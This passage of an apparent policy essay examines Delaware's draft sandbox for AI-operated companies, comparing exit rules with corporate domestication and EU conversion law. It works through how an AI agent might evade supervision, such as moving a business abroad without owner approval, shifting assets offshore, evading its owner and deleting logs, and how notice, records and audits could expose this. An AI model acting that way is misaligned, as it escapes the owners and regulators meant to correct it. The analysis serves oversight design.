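Conditions can also create better evidence of motive. Suppose every move needs the owner's approval. Suppose also that 20 per cent of companies with misaligned agents move without it, and that 1 per cent of the others do so by mistake. Of the earlier 10,000 companies, 40 with misaligned agents and 98 others would break the rule. The probability of misalignment after an unapproved move is then about 29 per cent, compared with 4 per cent after any move when there is no rule.

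Ordinary companies already have to meet some of these conditions when they move their incorporation abroad. Under the Delaware Code's *Domestication of non-United States entities* and the provisions that follow it, a Delaware corporation needs a board resolution and the votes of a majority of its voting shares, with at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. If it stops being a Delaware corporation, it must agree that people can still serve it with legal papers there over obligations from when it was one. It keeps its debts and does not have to wind up its business.

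The Delaware Code normally requires approval by owners entitled to more than half of an LLC's profits, but the LLC's agreement can specify another method. An owner could therefore presumably leave the decision to an AI agent, and the approval requirement would then not restrain the agent.

European law limits such conditions. Polbud, a Polish company, decided in 2011 to move its registered office to Luxembourg, but Poland required it to go through liquidation first. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Member States may not impose mandatory liquidation on companies* (2017), EU law protects such a move even when the real head office stays where it is. The company need not plan any real business in the new country, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the Court found that Poland's rule amounted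 to "a general presumption of the existence of abuse". The Court named bank guarantees as a milder way to protect creditors.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/2121* (2019) then set common rules for companies that convert from one member state's law to another's. An authority examines each conversion beforehand and must withhold a certificate if it determines, under national law, that the company has an abusive or fraudulent purpose, such as evading the law. Case-by-case review replaces a general presumption, but the authority must still judge motive, and the directive does not define abuse. If an AI agent operates the company, the authority might have little evidence of motive except documents the agent prepared for it.

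### Leaving under the Delaware draft

The Delaware General Assembly's draft has no procedure for an AIC to convert into another kind of company, merge, or transfer to another state or country. An owner who wanted to move the business under another country's law would apparently have to dissolve the AIC, settle its debts and start again. This resembles the Polish rule that the EU Court rejected, though there may be more reason to restrict exit during a temporary trial than under a general company law.

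| Condition | Delaware corporation moving its incorporation abroad | Owner taking an AIC out of the sandbox early |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 20 days to shareholders | To the state, immediately after the owner decides |
| Owner approval | Majority of voting shares | The owner makes the decision |
| Consent to home courts | For obligations from its time in Delaware | For proceedings related to the AIC's business, even after the owner leaves |
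| Records | No rule in the transfer provision | Two years' retention, with audit on request |

The agent cannot choose to dissolve the AIC; only the owner can, unless the operating agreement names an event that triggers dissolution. But the draft does not require the owner to approve a sale of the company's assets, so an AI manager might be able to transfer most of the business abroad while the AIC itself remained in Delaware. An owner could presumably prevent this with a clause in the operating agreement, which the manager must follow.

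The rules on records are stronger. Every applicant must swear to make all relevant records available for audit at the state's request, and must keep records of the test for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. These duties fall on the owner, which the sandbox requires to be an entity organized under Delaware law, so moving the AIC's servers to X would not end them. The owner can read any record the AIC keeps and, like the agent, must document its own actions in signed records. If an instruction to the agent counts as an action, an auditor could use these records to find out who first proposed a move.

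The draft still leaves gaps. A company that rents its model over the internet cannot keep a copy of it, so the retained records might not be enough for a replay. The state learns of an early exit only after the owner has decided on it, although the application must include a plan for winding down the test and the sandbox committee can impose further requirements. The Act would also expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it, and the draft does not specify whether the two-year retention duty would still apply to a test that ended shortly before then.

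Officials could share an AIC's records with other state and federal agencies, and with representatives of a foreign country that supervises the AIC's activities. If the dentists' company were an AIC, Delaware could send its logs to the German regulator even after the servers had left Germany. But Delaware would not have to send them, and X's officials might never ask for them. The draft also sets no conditions on how a foreign government treats the records, which could worry a company whose customers have reason to fear that government.

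The draft's exemption from freedom-of-information requests lets honest companies hand over trade secrets to inspectors without showing them to competitors. But it also leaves journalists, researchers and injured customers with little way to check whether officials ever use their audit powers. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the report could not include anything the law keeps confidential.

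Forming an AIC could itself be a sign of good faith, since the owner accepts audits that an ordinary company might avoid. The sign would probably be weak, because the owner also gets a liability shield, which could attract evasive owners too. Governor Matt Meyer described the plan to WHYY as "some loose regulation", and loose supervision puts little burden on an evasive company.

### Good reasons to leave a regulator

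A home regulator can be abusive, and Delaware law already provides for this by letting a foreign company move its legal home there temporarily in an emergency, or under the immediate threat of one. Such emergencies include war, revolution and the confiscation of a material part of the company's property. The company normally files its papers at least 30 days ahead, and they stay closed to public inspection unless it moves. A company that prepares its departure in secret may therefore be acting prudently, even though secrecy is one of the badges of fraud.

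Delaware's draft could also give companies a reason to leave. The Secretary of State could suspend an owner's participation and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was doing something "harmful to the interests of this State". The owner could appeal to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary chairs, but could not appeal the committee's own decisions to suspend or revoke. An agent that advised its owner to avoid such a regulator might be giving sound advice.

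Regulators can have financial motives too. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that he sees the AIC as a strategy "to get more money in through the corporate franchise". The draft sets the annual tax at $1,000 for each AIC, so the state would need to attract many of them to raise much money. An official who depended on that income might make it hard for AICs to leave, or supervise them too gently so that none wanted to.

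One answer is to choose conditions that do not require the home regulator's consent. For example, an independent custodian could hold the records, and the owner could approve the move. An emergency exception would help companies that cannot wait. Delaware's law has one, which lets the Secretary of State waive the 30 days. But an evasive company can also claim an emergency, so somebody has to judge the claim. If the agent is the only one reporting abuse, the owner should contact the regulator directly before approving the move.

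A second objection is that conditions on exit protect established companies. A legal opinion that costs €5,000 is trivial for a large firm but could cancel a small one's entire saving. Companies that left before the rules took effect would keep their advantage. Critics already suspect Delaware's plan of favouritism, and WHYY reports that James Comer is concerned it would lock out competitors. Regulators could reduce the burden by exempting small companies, but many AI-operated companies may be small enough to qualify.

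If leaving becomes difficult, some owners will also avoid the supervised form from the start. The AIC's advocates already warn of commerce moving offshore, though according to Fasken, critics say targeted regulation and no regulation are not the only options. Strict exit rules could still lead an owner to choose an ordinary LLC or a foreign company that no AI regulator would audit, and the sandbox would then contain mostly companies that never intended to leave.

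The threat that companies will leave can also improve regulation, much as Romano argues competition between states does. A regulator has less reason to correct its mistakes if its companies cannot leave. Requiring companies only to give notice and keep records preserves most of this pressure, but a power to block moves could remove it.

### What each mistake costs

If an auditor treats an innocent move as evasion, the company loses its saving and other companies may be deterred from lawful moves. Agents can also learn to avoid cheap countries just because an auditor might disapprove, which makes them worse at their job. If the auditor misses a case of evasion, customers and the public remain exposed to whatever the company does unobserved. If the agent was also evading its owner, the owner may lose the chance to correct it.

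The balance depends on how strict the response is. In the earlier illustration, 2,940 companies without misaligned agents moved to a less supervised place, as did 120 companies with them, a ratio of 24.5 to 1. Suppose blocking a move costs an innocent company €4,000 a year, and keeping an independent copy of its records costs it €300. Blocking every move would then cost innocent companies €98,000 a year for each company with a misaligned agent that was stopped. Keeping copies would cost them €7,350, but a copy would help an auditor investigate without stopping the agent.

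If a regulator wrongly delays a company's move, the company can usually move a month later and still get most of the saving, but nobody can recover logs that an agent has already deleted. This favours a short delay to copy records over a long inquiry into motive, except when the company is fleeing confiscation and even a month may be too long.
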